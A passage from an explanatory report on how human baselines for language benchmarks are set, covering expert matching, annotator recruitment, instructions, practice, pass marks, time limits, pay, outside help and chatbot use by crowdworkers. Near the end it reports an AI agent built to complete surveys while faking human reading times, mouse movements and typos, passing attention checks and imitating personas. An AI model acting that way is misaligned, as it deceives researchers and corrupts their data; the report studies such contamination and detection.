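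Matching questions to specialists' fields can change the estimate considerably. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from three fields, and each specialist gets 60% right in their own field and 20% in each of the other two. If every specialist takes the whole test, the average score is 33%. If specialists answer only the questions in their own field, the average is 60%. The 33% estimates what one specialist can do alone across all three fields, and the 60% estimates what three specialists, one from each field, could do together if they divided the questions by field. A company considering whether a model could replace its specialist in one field needs the matched figure.

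*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) matched experts to the subfields of its questions. The 405 questions ask for the outcome of a recent experiment in one of 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The study recruited these experts separately from the experts who had written the questions. They answered about 20% of the questions correctly, and the models answered between 14% and 26% correctly.

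With unmatched experts, a score of 20% might only mean that they didn't know the field. Matching makes that less likely, so the low score probably reflects how hard it is to predict experiments. The experts also had a good sense of which outcomes could be predicted without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models showed no such pattern. But Sehwag and colleagues had no unmatched group, so their study can't show how many points matching added.

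The word "expert" can also cover very different levels of training. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 203 difficult chemistry questions, reports that human experts scored 36.3% and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 27.8%. It defines domain experts as chemistry majors at top-ranked universities, so the result shows that the model did worse than good chemistry students, but not how either would compare with a working chemist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them, because a comparison with "experts" is hard to interpret without those details.

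### Testing the wrong people

When a team tests whoever is easiest to recruit, it often tests the benchmark's own authors. They cost little and are attentive, but they know what the benchmark is meant to test, and often the answers too. An author's high score shows that the questions make sense to the person who designed them, but not how well an outsider would do. RACE had its authors check exam questions that other people had written, but it still reported the resulting figure as a human ceiling in its results table.

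Acquaintances are the next easiest to recruit. *PICon* (2026) tests whether AI systems playing a fictional person stay consistent under questioning. Its human baseline comes from 63 people recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The researchers added participants in five waves and stopped when the averages no longer changed significantly. This is a reasonable way to decide when a sample is large enough, but it doesn't make the sample representative. If each wave consists of friends of the previous one, the average can settle on a value that is wrong for everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that their recruitment limits how representative the sample is.

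Most of *PICon*'s participants were in their twenties, thirties or forties, and the sample leaned towards Korean nationals. Participants needed only enough English to chat, so some probably answered in a second language and may have contradicted themselves by choosing the wrong word. If that happened often, the baseline understates how consistent people are, which would make it easier for an AI system to appear as consistent as a human.

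Filtering crowdworkers by location is a weak safeguard against this problem. For ReCoRD, another reading test in SuperGLUE, the researchers required crowdworkers to be in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. That rule excludes many fluent readers and admits many people who are still learning English. Declerck and colleagues recommend that researchers ask about languages and nationality directly and publish the answers. Non-native readers can be the right choice for some tests. RACE's questions are meant for Chinese learners of English, so a pupil in Beijing is closer to the intended reader than a native speaker is.

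Specialists are harder to find. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people work with AI, reviewed 13 papers on language technology that included user evaluations. Only three recruited experts in the relevant field. The others relied on crowdworkers and students or didn't describe their users' background. *SPHERE* suggests working with organisations that already have the right people, as one team did when it recruited through an online mental health service to test a training system for counsellors.

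Even people with relevant expertise may have the wrong kind. The task in Word-in-Context, part of SuperGLUE, is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the gold labels are based on distinctions in dictionaries and similar resources. The annotators whose answers gave the human baseline of 80% were not lexicographers. Declerck and colleagues gave six of the items to 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen, who presumably thought about words more than most people do. The majority agreed with the gold label on only three. For example, 17 said that "fall" means different things in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but the gold label is that the meaning is the same.

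Six items are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, and the researchers were looking for disagreement. Still, knowing about language technology evidently wasn't enough for the participants to predict which distinctions a dictionary would make. Lexicographers might score well above 80%, and their score would be the right baseline for a model that helps compile dictionaries. For a claim about how ordinary readers understand words, the annotators who weren't lexicographers are closer to the right group, even if some of their answers don't match the dictionary.

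## Instructing and training the annotators

Researchers typically describe the task to annotators, show them worked examples, let them practise with feedback, exclude anyone below a pass mark, and test the rest on items they haven't seen. The description, examples and practice affect how people understand the question, and the pass mark affects who answers it, so all of them can change the final score.

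In 2019, Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance on GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks that includes CoLA and preceded SuperGLUE. Their crowdworkers learned each task from a short description and 20 practice items.

### Describing the task

Researchers have to reword their question so that an outsider can answer it, and the rewording can change the question. For CoLA, Nangia and Bowman told their workers that someone had spoken each sentence, and asked them to judge from its fluency whether the speaker was a native speaker of English. Most people can do that without knowing what linguists mean by "acceptable". But it isn't quite the same as judging acceptability, because native speakers sometimes say things a linguist would reject, and much of what learners say is acceptable. The wording may have contributed to the gap between these workers and the linguistics students.

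In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested how much people depend on the task description. The task was entailment, or deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Some participants got a proper instruction, some got an instruction for a different task, and others got an irrelevant remark, such as "Single-family zoning is bad", or nothing at all. Everyone answered yes or no, and the researchers scored every answer as an entailment judgment.

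People given an irrelevant remark mostly did the entailment task anyway, scoring 79% when the remark was a complaint about inflections. Those given a misleading instruction followed it, and they scored zero on entailment when asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning.

The score of zero overstates how much a poor description would lower scores on an ordinary benchmark. For the misleading instructions, Webson and colleagues picked sentence pairs on which the two tasks had opposite answers, so anyone who followed the instructions perfectly would score zero. On a real benchmark, a person following a slightly wrong description loses points only on items where its rule and the benchmark's rule give different answers. The 79% may also be unusually high, because the pairs were easy and people may naturally judge entailment when they see two sentences and a yes-or-no choice. A limited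 search found no experiment that varied only the instructions on a full benchmark.

Researchers may leave a task out of a benchmark if people do badly on it. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, tried and later dropped several tasks. On one, spotting insincere questions on the website Quora, people scored 66.7 and BERT, a Google language model, scored 67.2. On another, recognising paraphrases, people got 84% right and BERT 91.9%. Wang and colleagues warn that these human scores depend on how clear their instructions were and on the workers' effort and ability.

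SuperGLUE excluded tasks that people could not do well without extensive training. Its overall human baseline of 89.8 therefore describes tasks selected partly because people could learn them quickly. As with LAMBADA, the selection of items accounts for some of the human score.

### Adding worked examples

Worked examples can settle cases that the task description leaves open. The BoolQ instructions for SuperGLUE's workers include a passage about a US rule that bans minors' access to e-cigarettes and requires a photo ID to buy them. The question is "is vaping illegal if you are under 18?", and the given answer is yes. A strict reader could object that the passage covers selling e-cigarettes to minors but mentions no law against using them. Workers learn from this example not to read that strictly, which should bring their answers closer to the gold labels on similar items. Another example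 shows them the limits of loose reading. Badgers and wolverines belong to the same family, but the answer to whether they are the same animal is no.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 benchmarks and found that crowdworkers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions when they wrote items. The data therefore contained too many similar items, so the benchmarks can overstate how well models do.

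The effect on people who answer such items is less certain. Annotators who see the same examples as the item writers would know the most common kinds of item in advance, and would probably score higher than annotators who see other examples. The human baseline could then be too high for the same reason as the model's score.

People need few or no examples for some tasks. In *CLUES*, Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested people on six English tasks, such as finding the names of people in a news story. They report that people did well whether they were given a few labelled examples or only a description of the task. These tasks have familiar rules, and examples probably matter more when a benchmark's rules are unusual.

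### Practising with feedback

In practice rounds, people answer items and then see the gold labels. Nangia and Bowman gave workers four pages of five items each, with a button at the bottom that revealed the correct labels and marked wrong answers in red. SuperGLUE used a similar procedure, as did CLUE (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a suite of nine Chinese tasks unrelated to CLUES. TAPE (Taktasheva, Shavrina and colleagues, 2022), a Russian benchmark, also had a training stage.

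| Benchmark | Practice items | Help during practice | Who took the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 20 | Gold labels after every five items | Workers with at least 65% right |
| SuperGLUE | Up to 30 | Gold label after each item | Workers at or above the median who had done at least five items |
| CLUE | 30 to 50 | Gold labels, then discussion with other annotators | Annotators who felt confident about the task |
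| TAPE | 5 to 20 | Written instructions with explained examples | Workers with at least 60% right |

Discussion probably helps annotators correct their misunderstandings, but it also makes their answers less independent. If three annotators agree on a wrong reading of the rule, all three will make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct them.

The amount of practice people need depends on the task. In one CLUE task, three annotators decided whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, and after practising they scored 94%, 97% and 95%. In another, they sorted descriptions of apps into 119 categories and scored 54%, 80% and 50%. Even 50 practice items can cover at most 50 of the 119 categories, so the annotators must have met many categories for the first time in the test. Their majority vote, used as the human baseline, scored 66%, three points above the best model, which had trained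 on about 12,000 labelled descriptions. People who knew the categories well might have had a much larger lead.

A benchmark can reuse human scores from an earlier one. *FewCLUE* (2021) took CLUE's human scores for the tasks the two suites share, tested people on three new tasks in the same way, and reported an overall human score of 82.4%.

### Setting a pass mark

Nangia and Bowman set a pass mark of 65%, or 13 correct answers out of 20. They kept it low because they only wanted to encourage a reasonable effort. It could not have excluded many people anyway, since workers could change their answers after seeing the labels.

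Even without that loophole, a pass mark can be easier or harder than it looks. On a yes-or-no task, someone guessing at random has about a 13% chance of getting 13 or more out of 20. TAPE's mark of 60% gives a guesser a 25% chance on its pronoun task, which had 20 practice items, but only about a 1% chance on its science questions, which had seven practice items with four options each. (These are calculations made for this reference.)

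SuperGLUE's median rule can exclude almost half the workers even on a task where nearly everyone does well. Because a worker could qualify after five items, some may also have passed by luck.

Excluding workers who score badly in practice changes whom the human baseline represents. If they scored badly because they weren't trying, excluding them gives a better estimate of what attentive people can do. If they tried and still found the task hard, excluding them makes the baseline too high for attentive people in general, though it may be right for people with an aptitude for the task. Researchers can't tell from a practice score alone which kind of worker they are excluding.

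Very easy items are a better test of effort. Taktasheva and colleagues mixed in control items chosen for being unambiguous, and kept only the answers of annotators who got more than half of them right. Someone who fails that check has probably misunderstood the task or isn't trying. But annotators also had to meet the 60% pass mark, which could still exclude people who were making an effort.

### Testing on fresh items

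People may remember the labels of practice items, so researchers need to test them on new items. For nearly every task, including CoLA, Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 items. The human score averaged 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT.

People did better than BERT on six of the nine tasks. Two of the three on which they did worse were the paraphrase tasks QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and MRPC, which asks the same about pairs of sentences. The gap was largest on QQP, where people got 80.4% right and BERT got 89.3%.

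Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched QQP's labels, and they did not have the material its creators had used. In their sample of the data, "How do you prepare for a job interview?" counts as a paraphrase of a question about preparing for a *first* job interview. But a question about which countries offer Indian students free education does not count as a paraphrase of one about which *European* countries offer them mostly free university education. If a rule explains both labels, few people would find it from 20 practice items, whereas BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs.

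### Separating unclear rules from hard items

People could also have lost points because some pairs were hard to judge even under a clear rule. Nangia and Bowman tried to separate the two explanations by looking only at items on which all five workers agreed. This excludes both items that the instructions left unclear and items that people found hard, but BERT's score on the remaining items helps to distinguish the two. BERT had so many labels to learn from that it should have learned any rule the instructions didn't make clear, so its score should rise only if the excluded items were hard.

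They also trained BERT on at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 labelled items per task, to bring its situation closer to the workers'. The table gives accuracy on the two paraphrase tasks and on MNLI, an entailment task. The MNLI figure is the average of its two test sets.

| | QQP | MRPC | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all items | 80.4% | 80.8% | 92.4% |
| BERT, all items | 89.3% | 85.4% | 86.3% |
| People, unanimous items | 89.4% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
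| BERT, unanimous items | 92.5% | 88.9% | 93.6% |
| BERT trained on up to 5,000 items | 82.2% | 85.4% | 76.7% |
| BERT trained on 1,000 items | 77.8% | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| BERT trained on 500 items | 75.4% | 74.0% | 62.4% |

On unanimous items, people gained about nine points on each paraphrase task, while BERT gained three or four. On MNLI, the gains were about six points for people and seven for BERT. These results fit the idea that unclear rules were the main problem on the paraphrase tasks, and that the disputed MNLI items were hard for both people and BERT.

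When all five workers agreed about a QQP pair, their answer still differed from the gold label about 11% of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to have led all five to the same answer in these cases. Either the labeling rule differs from what an ordinary reader would expect, or some of the labels are wrong.

Across all nine tasks, people averaged 93.7 on unanimous items and BERT averaged 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Some of that growth comes from using people's own answers to choose the items. Suppose every item in a yes-or-no task is equally hard and equally clear, and every worker has an 80% chance of getting each one right. A majority vote of five workers would be right 94.2% of the time across all items, and 99.9% of the time on items where all five agreed, because five people rarely all make the same random mistake. A model whose mistakes were unrelated to the workers'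 mistakes would score no higher on the unanimous items than on the full set.

This bias is probably larger on tasks where workers often disagree, so the contrast between the paraphrase tasks and MNLI is weaker evidence than it appears. Researchers could avoid most of the bias by using one group of workers to choose the items and another to answer them.

The results with less training data support the same conclusion. On both paraphrase tasks, BERT outscored people when it had up to 5,000 labelled items but not when it had 1,000, when it scored below them, so its lead did depend on seeing many labels. But having fewer labels hurt BERT even more on MNLI, where the workers had little trouble with the instructions. BERT was evidently using the labels to learn both the task and patterns specific to the dataset. This experiment can't separate the two, or show how well people would do after 1,000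 practice items.

The unclear rules affected a well-known comparison. Wang and colleagues report that by early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4 on GLUE, 1.3 points above the human baseline. If people had merely matched BERT on the two paraphrase tasks, their average would have been about 88.7, slightly above the model's score, according to a calculation made for this report.

### Scores before and after training on SC-G4

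*See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports human scores on one benchmark, SC-G4, from before and after the annotators were trained. SC-G4 consists of 1,835 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote to exploit its own weaknesses, such as counting letters. The human scores show how often the annotators, who were undergraduates on English programmes, correctly judged whether GPT-4's answers were right. Checking an answer is a different task from producing one, so these scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 45% on the benchmark.

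| Stage | Accuracy | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0% | 20 | Five |
| After training | 90.2% | 100 | The same five |
| After training, without the one who failed | 92.5% | The same 100 | Four |
| Formal annotation | 96.7% | The benchmark itself | Those who passed |

The figures rise by almost 16 points, but the whole rise can't be attributed to training. The first two stages used different items, and a set of 20 could easily be several points harder or easier than a set of 100. It is also unclear how Chen and colleagues combined the first answers. They describe the 81.0% as a majority-vote figure, but a majority vote on 20 items can only score a multiple of 5%. The figure may instead be the average of the five individual scores, which would mean that 81 of 100 judgements were right.

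The average rose from 90.2% to 92.5% entirely because one of the five people was left out, not because of learning. That person must have scored 81% for both averages to be correct (5 × 90.2 − 4 × 92.5 = 81).

Chen and colleagues got the 96.7% by comparing the annotators' first answers with the final labels, which were those same answers after checking and revision. Any mistake the checkers missed therefore counted as correct, and they reviewed only a random 10% of the annotations by hand.

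Training probably helped, since a nine-point jump between the first two stages would be large for chance alone. To measure the effect properly, researchers could randomly assign people to trained and untrained groups, give both groups the same items, and score them against labels fixed in advance.

### Ability or the dataset's habits

Nangia and Bowman call their baseline conservative and believe that people would score higher with more training. One argument for more training is that misunderstanding a question doesn't show a lack of ability. The models in the comparison had also seen thousands of labelled items, so 20 seems few for a person.

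The argument against giving annotators practice is that it may teach them to predict the labels without making them better at the underlying task. Parmar and colleagues similarly worry that models may learn the dataset creators' instructions instead of the task. Someone who had studied 1,000 QQP pairs might score 90% by learning which differences within a pair don't affect Quora's labels, without getting better at understanding English questions.

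Both arguments are right about some kinds of training. If researchers can state the benchmark's rule, people should know it before the test, because otherwise the score partly measures how well they guess the rule. In a dictionary-based test, for example, researchers can tell people how finely the dictionary divides meanings. If researchers can't state the rule, as with QQP, any improvement from practice is more likely to come from learning patterns specific to the dataset. Scores from trained people are still useful for estimating how high a model could score, but they are poor evidence of how well people understand language.

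Researchers can report both trained and untrained scores. Nangia and Bowman's workers answered their first five practice items before seeing any of the labels. If the website had locked those answers, the same study could have produced an untrained score for each task with almost no extra effort.

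## Setting time limits, pay and outside help

Even when annotators understand a task, their scores depend on how long they can spend on each item, what they earn and what help they can use. Researchers can set a hard cut-off, which ends the item when time runs out, or just suggest how long to take. Paying per item can also limit time, because people who work slowly earn less per hour.

### Forty seconds with a long article

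The clearest evidence on strict time limits comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 6,737 four-option questions about stories and magazine articles that average roughly 4,000 words. Forty-five crowdworkers who had passed a reading test did both a timed and an untimed version of the task.

In the timed version, a worker first read the question and the options, with no time limit. They then pressed a button to reveal the article and had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. After that the article disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer. A missing answer counted as wrong. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 40 seconds is enough to read 160 words, or about 4% of the average article.

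In the untimed version, workers took 50 to 60 minutes to read the whole article and answer 20 questions about it. The table gives the results.

| Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individuals, timed | 48.2% |
| Individuals, untimed | 91.2% |
| Majority vote of three new readers, untimed | 93.5% |

The first two figures, which differ by 43 points, are the ones to compare, because the third is a majority vote. Random guessing would score 25%, so if the skimmers guessed whenever they couldn't find the answer, they found it for only about 31% of the questions. They were evidently trying, because they got 83.8% right on control questions that a quick search could answer.

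The two versions also differed in ways other than time. Timed workers saw one question at a time, each from a different article, while untimed workers answered all 20 questions on the same article and could earn larger bonuses for accuracy. The untimed workers' answers also helped decide the gold labels, which makes 91.2% slightly too high. These differences probably explain only a small part of the 43-point gap, but a comparison that varied only the time would be better evidence of the time limit's effect.

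The skimmers also improved, from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the skimmers developed better ways of searching. Removing less accurate workers may explain some of the rise, but a time limit probably lowers people's scores more when they aren't used to it.

The time limit determines whether people outscored the best model of 2021. That model scored 55.4%, 36 points below the untimed individuals and 7 points above the skimmers. Its access to the article was limited too, since its input contained only about 300 words of extracted sentences.

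### Selecting questions that skimmers miss

QuALITY's hard subset is the 49.9% of questions that at least three of the five timed workers got wrong. The majority vote of the new readers, who had no time limit, was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others. Setting aside questions that a keyword search can answer makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model understands a long text.

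But the skimmers' score on the hard subset can't show how much a time limit lowers accuracy. At most two of the five skimmers' answers to each hard question were right, so their accuracy on the subset can't exceed 40%. A fair comparison needs either the full set of questions or a new group of skimmers.

New skimmers would probably do better on the hard subset, because luck affects which questions end up in it. A question that 60% of skimmers can answer has a 32% chance of being classed as hard. A question that nobody can answer in time has a 10% chance of being classed as easy, because three or more of the five skimmers may guess correctly. Both figures were calculated for this report. New readers would probably do worse on LAMBADA, because its filter kept some passages that two readers had guessed by luck.

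The hard subset may also contain more flawed questions, because a skimmer who finds the right answer is still marked wrong if the gold label is mistaken. Untimed workers judged 92.8% of the hard questions to be clear and answerable, compared with 95.1% of the easy ones. The difference is small, but it could account for some of the gap between 89.1% and 97.0%.

### Reading without going back

Some time limits also prevent rereading, which can lower scores even when people have plenty of time to answer. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), people saw a sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and then had five seconds to answer a question about it, with late answers counted as wrong.

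One of the sentences was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and the question was whether the man hunted the deer. Readers tend to take the deer as the thing he hunted until they reach "ran". In print, they could reread the sentence to work out its structure, but here the earlier words had disappeared. People gave the gold answer, "no", 13.3% of the time on sentences of this type. The sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, so some careful readers wouldn't give the gold answer either. Across seven difficult types of sentence, people averaged 28.3%.

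The models received the whole sentence as text, along with solved examples of other kinds of sentence, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 74.5%. Some of its 46-point lead may be due to how people saw the sentences, but the study didn't test anyone who could reread them, so the size of that effect is unknown. This matters less for comparing types of sentence, which was the study's main purpose, because people read the easier versions under the same restrictions.

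Researchers can prevent rereading without limiting time. In *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a study of reading times, participants pressed the space bar to reveal each word at their own pace but couldn't return to earlier words. To measure how much each restriction lowers accuracy, researchers could test people on the same questions with words appearing at a fixed pace, with words revealed at the reader's own pace, and with the full text on screen.

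Some tests only work if participants are restricted. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023), Vaidya, Turek and Huth had 100 people guess upcoming words in story transcripts that repeated the same span two to four times. Each word appeared for 400 milliseconds. At each prompt, participants saw the previous ten words again and had ten seconds to type the next one. People and GPT-2 were about equally accurate the first time through. On the repeats, GPT-2 became nearly perfect, while people improved only modestly. The study was about memory, and people who could see the whole transcript could have copied the answer.

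The same set-up would be a poor way to estimate human accuracy on LAMBADA, because the missing word appears earlier in most passages and a reader who could see only the last ten words would often have to recall it from memory.

### Late answers and rushed ones

Researchers who set a time limit also have to decide how to score people who run out of time. *HoT* (2025) gave participants two minutes to judge whether each AI-written answer was correct. It counted a timeout as a judgement of "incorrect", on the grounds that the person probably had little confidence in the answer. Under this rule, someone who ran out of time on every question would score 100% on the wrong answers and 0% on the right ones, so their overall score would equal the share of answers that were wrong. Counting timeouts separately would avoid this.

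Some of the participants also chose answers at random near the end to finish quickly, so the researchers discarded responses that took less than five seconds. A minimum time can also discourage rushing. In the pilot for *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), a study of reasoning about what other people think, the first 50 participants took a median of one minute. The researchers suspected that these participants were rushing, so they disabled the "Next" button for the first 60 seconds for all later participants. This removes the incentive to answer immediately, but it doesn't ensure that participants read the text.

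### Suggested paces

A suggested pace may make people hurry even if they are free to take longer. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced SQuAD1.1, recommended that workers answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. For SQuAD2.0, which added questions that the text doesn't answer, *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) asked workers to spend a minute on each question. The human scores on the two versions can't show whether the slower pace helped, because the questions and the way of combining answers also changed.

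*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Its human baseline comes from one participant, who answered 250 of them with internet access and gave true answers to 94%. Lin and colleagues suggested spending two minutes per question, but the participant spent less. They suspect that about two of the missing six points reflect disagreement with their marking and that the rest were mistakes, which they think were likely at that speed. If they are right, a more careful participant might have scored about 98%.

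People need far longer for some tasks. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tested people on 30 difficult web-search questions and let them give up after an hour. They got 15 right, and the median attempt took 55 minutes. A one-hour limit would have cut short at least five attempts at the ten Thai questions, although the paper doesn't say how many of those led to a right answer.

A hard cut-off is justified when speed is part of the ability being measured, or when unlimited time would let people avoid the task, as in the memory study. It is harder to justify when the claim is about understanding, because people can run out of time without misunderstanding anything. In that case, researchers can allow generous time and report how long people took. No recent experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to different time limits on the same language benchmark, so nobody can say how much a typical limit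 lowers a baseline.

### Pay

Low pay per item can put people under time pressure even if the instructions don't mention time. LAMBADA's first readers earned 2.2 cents for a passage of about 75 words. Reading one at an ordinary speed takes about 19 seconds, so a worker who read each passage once and spent no time thinking or typing would earn about $4.20 an hour. To earn $9 an hour, the rate for SQuAD1.1, they would have to finish a passage every nine seconds.

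In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may have lowered some of SuperGLUE's human scores. For five SuperGLUE tasks, the table shows how far the best score among the top five systems exceeds the human score.

| Task | Hourly pay | Human score | Best system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (reading) | $3.60 | 91.7 | 4.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | $17.00 | 93.6 | 2.4 |
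| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | $23.75 | 89.0 | 3.4 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | $23.75 | 100.0 | −0.6 |
| MultiRC (reading) | Not declared | 81.8 | 7.8 |

Among the tasks with a known rate, the systems' lead is largest where pay was lowest, as the suggestion would predict. But workers on ReCoRD scored higher than those on BoolQ, who earned more than six times as much. Pay could explain the pattern, but so could the differences in the tasks' difficulty and in the training workers received. To measure the effect of pay, researchers would have to randomly assign workers to different pay rates for the same items.

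A limited search found no such experiment on a language benchmark. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial with about 3,000 participants that will measure both performance and AI use. It runs until the end of December 2026.

Researchers can offset the pressure to hurry by paying for accuracy. QuALITY's untimed workers earned $6.50 per article plus an average of $8.13 in bonuses for answers that matched the majority, so more than half of their pay depended on accuracy. Today, workers could also earn such bonuses by asking a chatbot instead of reading carefully.

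### Search, notes and AI tools

How much help participants should get depends on what the human score is meant to show. TruthfulQA's participant could search the web, so the 94% shows how truthfully one person could answer with a browser, not how many people believe the misconceptions. The same person would probably have scored lower from memory. None of the models in the main comparison could search the web, and the best of them gave true answers to 58% of the questions.

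When a task has many steps, people without notes or a calculator may fail because they forget an intermediate result. *AwarenessBench* (2026) allowed its 36 participants pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but banned search engines and chatbots. It told them to expect at most about five hours of work and recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes. *HoT* banned scratch paper, so its participants had to keep track of each argument in their heads.

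If people use AI tools, the result measures people and AI working together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that human scores on six of its tasks may be too high for this reason.

AI help doesn't always raise accuracy, however. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), online workers judged whether claims were true. Retrieved documents and AI-written explanations each improved their accuracy overall, and the explanations also saved time. But when an explanation was wrong, workers relied on it too much and did worse than those who had no help. A human baseline from people using AI tools will therefore include some of the AI's mistakes.

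### Online workers who use chatbots

Researchers can decide what help to allow, but they can't easily enforce those rules with online workers. Chatbots were not yet widely used when the human baselines for LAMBADA and SuperGLUE appeared, so anyone who repeats those tests online now has to consider a new problem, which is how many of the answers come from AI.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT was released and on summaries written by ChatGPT. The detector classed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) under a stricter threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything,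 and the detector classed all five as human, which suggests that false alarms were rare.

Later estimates vary widely. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they couldn't have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. Nature's *Will AI ruin the social sciences — or revolutionize them?* (2026) reports that the psychologist Raluca Rilla and colleagues estimated the share of pasted chatbot output in their surveys at up to 45%.

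These studies all involved written answers, so their rates may not apply to multiple-choice benchmarks. Because choosing an option takes less effort than writing a summary, workers have less to gain from using a chatbot on easy items, but they may still be tempted to use one on long or difficult items.

When participants use a chatbot, the human baseline moves toward the chatbot's score. Suppose people would get 60% of items right unaided and a chatbot gets 90% right. If the chatbot supplies 9% of the answers, the human score becomes 0.91 × 60 + 0.09 × 90, or 62.7%. If it supplies a third, the human score is 70%, and the chatbot's measured lead falls from 30 points to 20. In general, if a share *c* of the answers comes from a model, the measured gap between people and that model is 1 − *c* times the true gap. This assumes that people use the chatbot equally often on easy and hard items. If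 they use it only on the hard ones, the human score will probably rise further.

### Bots and duplicate accounts

Some accounts may have no person answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself, with simulated reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also adjusted its answers to the person it was imitating, getting 95.5% of US state capitals right as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% as someone who hadn't finished high school. An agent like this could contaminate a baseline without producing suspiciously high scores.

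Westwood's experiment shows that such agents are possible, but not that they are common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

Surveys of online platforms disagree about how common AI agents are among respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk but in 1% or fewer everywhere else. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with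 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed may have been careless humans or humans using a chatbot. Both found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters whichever estimate is more accurate.

Bots can lower the measured human score rather than raise it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which appears to describe the same study of 5,200 respondents, the flagged responses showed poor comprehension and probably came from old-fashioned scripts. If people would score 90% on a four-option test, but 16% of the answers came from a script that clicks at random, the measured score would be about 80%.

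One person can also run several accounts. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that 33% to 56.4% of the accounts in two Mechanical Turk studies probably belonged to people with more than one. Duplicate accounts are a particular problem for majority votes. In the earlier example, five independent workers were each 80% accurate, and their majority vote was 94% accurate. If one person controls three of the five accounts and gives the same answer from each, the vote is only 80% accurate.

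### Prevention, detection and supervised testing

Asking people not to use AI helps a little. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to one of nine versions of the summary task. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% used AI. A direct request not to use it, combined with showing the text as an image that workers couldn't copy, reduced the share to 15.9%. A vaguer request for summaries in the workers' own words had little effect. The direct request also reduced the number of important keywords in the summaries that people apparently wrote themselves.

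The image would be a weaker obstacle now that chatbots can read images. A short time limit might still discourage people from consulting a chatbot, but a limit short enough to prevent it would also lower slow readers' scores.

Asking people afterwards whether they used AI misses many cases. In the same experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. General-purpose detectors can also be unreliable. GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries in the earlier Mechanical Turk study. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggests that unusual timing patterns in its data might come from bots, but acknowledges that response times aren't enough to detect AI use.

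Keystroke records are better evidence for written answers, because they can show that a participant didn't type the text. They are of little use when the answer is a single click, and they don't reveal whether someone retyped a chatbot's answer.

Prolific has developed a detector for automated agents. Retraction Watch reports that the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool. Even a perfect detector of automated agents could miss a person who reads the question, asks a chatbot on a phone and clicks the answer.

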